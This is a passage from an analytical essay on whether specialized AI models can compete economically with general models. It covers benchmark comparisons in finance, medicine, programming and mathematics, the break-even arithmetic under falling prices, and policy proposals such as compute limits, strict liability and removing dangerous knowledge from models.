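Much of this advantage doesn't require dangerous freedom, though. A program can pick its own training examples without being able to move money. Autonomy also comes in degrees. Trading programs act faster than any person can check, but firms limit what they may trade and how much they can lose. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

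An agent that has to finish a whole job will run into unfamiliar subjects more often than a tool that answers one question at a time, so customers who want agents have another reason to prefer general models. The link is indirect, because an agent can still be fairly narrow, as a self-driving car is.

### Comparisons from 2023 to 2025

The best-known early test was in finance. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg trained on financial documents and general text. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues compared the model's published results with those of GPT-4, a general model, and of small models each trained for a single task (*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, 2023). The scores below are out of 100.

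| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone toward a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial contracts | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. Li, Chan and colleagues think this may be because GPT-4 was larger, so the result is better evidence that size helps than that generality does. The small models did best on two tasks, but they were fragile. The small model that found names scored 83 when its training documents resembled the test and 17 when they didn't.

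Results were similar in medicine. In November 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, with carefully chosen prompts and no further training, scored 90.2% on a set of US medical exam questions. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%.

OpenAI made a closer comparison in February 2025, with models from the same family. It had trained a version of its general model o1 further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Engineers also wrote a strategy in which the system generated thousands of possible programs, grouped similar ones and chose up to 50 to submit for each problem. This system scored 213 points, about the same as the median contestant. OpenAI's next general model, o3, later scored 396 on the same problems, which was enough for a gold medal. It had the same limit on submissions and used no special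 strategy.

On Codeforces, a programming contest site, o1 had a rating of 1,673 and its specialized version 2,214. Specialization made o1 much better, but o3, the next general model, surpassed the specialized version with a rating of 2,724.

A general model also outscored specialized systems in mathematics. In 2024, two specialized Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model scored 35 in the official four and a half hours, working in ordinary language. However, the problems differed between the two years, and the Gemini version was somewhat specialized, because Google had given it extra training in reasoning and a collection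 of good solutions.

### Newer results in medicine

The latest comparisons in medicine contradict each other. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*, compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two AI tools for doctors. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, the best general model answered 97.4% of licensing exam questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On realistic medical conversations, the best general model scored 88.0%, and the two specialized tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

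Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. In their study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions from their own specialties, without knowing which system had written which answer. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to Claude Opus 4.8 in 38% of comparisons, and the rest were ties or losses. Counting wins minus losses against all three general models, OpenEvidence led by 25 percentage points on accuracy and 39 on source quality.

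Neither study is conclusive. A peer reviewer of the first objected in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that its design had fundamental flaws. In the second, OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, which only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed. Much of the disagreement may come from where the studies got their questions. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence users, whereas the earlier study took its real-world questions from doctors using ChatGPT. People may ask different tools different questions, and each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank from 25 points to 14 on an independent set of questions.

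Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points out that independent evidence about whether either kind of tool improves patients' health is also lacking.

Comparing medical models with the general models they came from is more useful for judging what medical training adds. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did this for several medical models, using questions about scientific articles, and found that medical training often brought little or no improvement. One possible reason, according to *HIVMedQA* (2025), is that training on a narrow set of medical texts can reduce the flexibility a model needs for open-ended questions.

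Medical training may help most when the model has to be small. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, far ahead of every medical model. But MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general commercial model. Both scores are low, so the comparison is better evidence about cost than about whether a hospital should use either model.

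### Specialists that win on private knowledge

The strongest recent result for a specialist model comes from the investment firm Bridgewater. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes a model trained to sort documents as the firm's investors would, for example by deciding whether a news article matters to someone who studies whole economies. General models got about half the answers right when the prompt only described the task. Detailed instructions from the firm's experts raised their best score to 78.2%, a score that Hedge Fund Alpha attributes to GPT-5.5.

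The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight general model from Alibaba. It had scored 44.8% before fine-tuning, according to Anaconda's *A hedge fund beat every frontier model it tested*. Training on labels from outside workers gave poor results because many of the labels were wrong. The team found doubtful labels by checking where a trained model disagreed with its own training data, and sent only those to the firm's experts. The final model scored 84.7% and cost 13.8 times less per task than the general models.

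This is a real advantage, but Bridgewater tested its own model and graded answers by whether they matched its investors' judgments, which no general model could have learned from public text. It also compared a model trained on those labels with models that weren't, so GPT-5.5 might have caught up if Bridgewater could have fine-tuned it on them too.

A legal model lost its lead much sooner. In a July 2026 Financial Times column, John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor report that the legal AI company Harvey and its partner Fireworks AI fine-tuned Kimi 2.6, a cheap Chinese model. Fine-tuning raised its performance by about 40%, to the level of the best general models, at one eleventh of the cost. But only days before the results came out, Anthropic had released a new Claude Opus model that performed better. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor say specialized models that supposedly matched the best general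 models have often matched only the previous generation. They think Bridgewater's lead may last longer because it depends on private knowledge.

### Specialists that are still general models

How these companies built their specialists matters for safety. Bridgewater and Harvey started with general models and added skills. Thomson Reuters built its own family of models the same way, starting from open-weight Qwen models because training from scratch would have been inefficient, according to its *Thomson Technical Report*. It needed no more than three dozen engineers and scientists, and at most 368 specialized chips.

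None of this training was meant to remove knowledge, so if Qwen can answer questions about viruses, Bridgewater's document sorter may be able to answer them too, perhaps less well. Running such a model privately for one task limits who can access that knowledge, but there is no added safety from the model lacking it.

Even when Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch, it used a lot of general text. Buyers pay for models that are good at one thing and don't seem to care whether those models are bad at everything else.

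### Where narrow systems keep an advantage

Some narrow systems are better than general models at their specific tasks because those tasks have little to do with language. AlphaFold's designers, for example, built knowledge of molecular geometry into the network and trained it on laboratory measurements of proteins, which ordinary text doesn't contain. A general model can explain what a protein does, but it would normally run AlphaFold or a similar program to predict an accurate structure.

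The economic pull toward general models is therefore weakest in fields with their own kinds of data, such as protein structures and weather measurements.

Small models can also be worth using because they are fast and cheap, or because a company can run them without sending data to anyone else. A product can also combine several of them. FirstPrinciples, a research organization, built a system that sends each question to the most suitable of ten models, made up of eight open-source models and two that it had fine-tuned. The system scored 98% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, matching or beating GPT-5 and other leading models of 2025. A score that high leaves little room for improvement, so the test can't show whether the system would keep up on harder problems.

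Commercial products use routers too, often to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. This divides work by difficulty, and both models may have the same dangerous knowledge. But routers can also be used for safety, as when Anthropic's safeguards pass restricted requests to an older model.

### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose a company can spend $2 million to build a specialist that saves $0.002 on every query compared with a general model. The number of queries it needs to recover the cost is

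$2,000,000 / $0.002 = 1 billion.

A company with a billion queries a year would recover its money in one year if prices stayed the same. But in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science was about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and fell to $0.0004 within 18 months.

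If the prices of the general model and the specialist both fall 13-fold in a year, the difference between them does too. The specialist then saves about $0.00015 a query, so a company that builds it at that point needs 13 billion queries to recover $2 million.

A company that builds it now gets the larger savings first. If the saving starts at s and shrinks smoothly by a factor of r each year, a company with q queries a year will save, over all future years,

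q × s / ln r

where ln is the natural logarithm. For r = 13, ln r is about 2.56. With a billion queries a year, the company would save about $780,000 in total and never recover the $2 million.

| Yearly fall in prices | Saving per query after one year | Queries needed at that saving | Queries per year needed to recover the cost of building now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.002 | 1 billion | Any number, given enough time |
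| 4.7-fold | $0.00043 | 4.7 billion | More than 1.5 billion |
| 13-fold | $0.00015 | 13 billion | More than 2.6 billion |
| 75-fold | $0.00003 | 75 billion | More than 4.3 billion |

Roodman and Bye found that prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competition brings the price down. A specialist therefore has a better chance of paying for itself at a task that general models mastered some time ago. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a specialist would need 1.6 to 2.3 billion queries a year to pay for itself.

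The calculation assumes that the specialist's price falls as fast as the general model's, at no extra cost. If the specialist's price stays fixed, the case for it is weaker. Suppose the general model starts at $0.003 a query and the specialist costs $0.001. If the general model's price falls 13-fold a year, it becomes the cheaper of the two after about five months, and the specialist would have to answer about 2.4 billion queries before then to break even.

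By the same measure, the 13.8-fold cost advantage of Bridgewater's model equals about one year of average price decline. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) makes a similar point about open-weight models in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. He thinks they threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because those developers' own models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

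All these figures are rough. Benchmarks measure the cost of an answer, but a business also pays for checking, failed attempts and connecting the model to its systems. Those costs probably fall more slowly than the cost of an answer. Building a specialist model also gets cheaper as the general models it starts from improve. And if a specialist is more accurate, as Bridgewater's was, it may be worth having even when it saves no money per query.

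### Limits on computation

Governments could make general models less attractive. Aguirre proposes a legal limit of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations on the total computation behind any model's output, and 10²⁰ operations per second on running it. When he wrote this in March 2025, no existing model had reached the first limit.

He thinks such limits are enforceable because so few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Suppliers could build in locks that let a chip connect only to approved chips, or that stop it after a licensed amount of computation. Inspectors would need only reports of how people use the chips, not access to the models or data.

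The limits would weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If language models improved at that rate, after five years the same limit would allow capabilities that now require nearly 100 times as much computation. The rate for language models may be much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considers a 60-fold yearly improvement, though its discussion also gives reasons to think this is too high.

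The limits would also miss small systems. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the leading models. Aguirre accepts that controlling computation will get harder. He argues that it would still gain time, and that governments could lower the limits or replace them with rules based on what a model can do.

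However, a developer could put all the permitted computation into one general model, and would probably want to, since skills learned in one domain often help in another. Limits on computation might therefore prevent the most powerful systems without making anyone build narrow ones.

### Liability for general systems

Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, meaning a victim could claim damages without proving that anyone was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible. A developer could avoid these rules by showing that its system is narrow, weak, passive or reliably controllable, but it would still be liable for carelessness.

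This could change the break-even calculation. Suppose the rules added an expected $0.0005 per query in insurance and damages to the cost of a general model. That cost wouldn't shrink as computers got cheaper. With a billion queries a year and prices falling 13-fold, the company in the example would recover its $2 million in about two and a half years instead of never.

Deciding what counts as narrow is difficult. If a court looked only at what a product is for, Bridgewater's document sorter would qualify, even though its weights still contain Qwen's general knowledge. Developers could then get the legal benefit without removing anything. Aguirre wants the developer to prove its case, and regulators could require a recovery test as part of the proof. He thinks regulators should assume that users of open-weight models will remove any safeguard that can be removed.

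Narrow systems shouldn't always face lighter rules either. Aguirre notes that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. He also wants licenses and safety standards to prevent the largest disasters, rather than relying on liability. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than it should.

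Rules in a single country could also push developers or customers elsewhere. To address this, Aguirre proposes an agreement that starts with the United States and China and is enforced through the chip supply. He admits that the political will is missing.

### Customers and cheaper methods of division

Customers could provide some of the pressure. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports growing demand for open-weight models that companies can customize more cheaply. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor add that many people are uneasy about depending on a few opaque models from a few companies.

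But these customers want lower prices, control and privacy. None of the companies described here chose a model because it lacked dangerous knowledge, though they might if that made the product better. A coding assistant with no knowledge of virology wouldn't need a filter for virology questions, so it wouldn't refuse harmless requests by mistake. An insurer might also charge less to cover it. So far, there is little sign that customers will pay more for such models.

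A more realistic approach may be to divide capabilities in a way that hardly affects the price. The economic arguments in this section are much weaker against a general model that lacks knowledge of only one or two dangerous subjects than against models that lack most abilities. The general model still spreads its training cost over nearly every customer, transfers skills between domains and handles tasks that cross them. Filtering its training data also adds little to the cost.

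Removable modules would preserve even more of the advantage, since one training run supplies every version. GRAM's loss was about 4% of a training run. If that share stayed the same on a $500 million run, the loss would be $20 million, or $0.00002 per query over a trillion queries. Developers would also pay for engineering and tests, so a rival that skipped both would have a small advantage. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that advantage and be easier to accept than a rule against general models.
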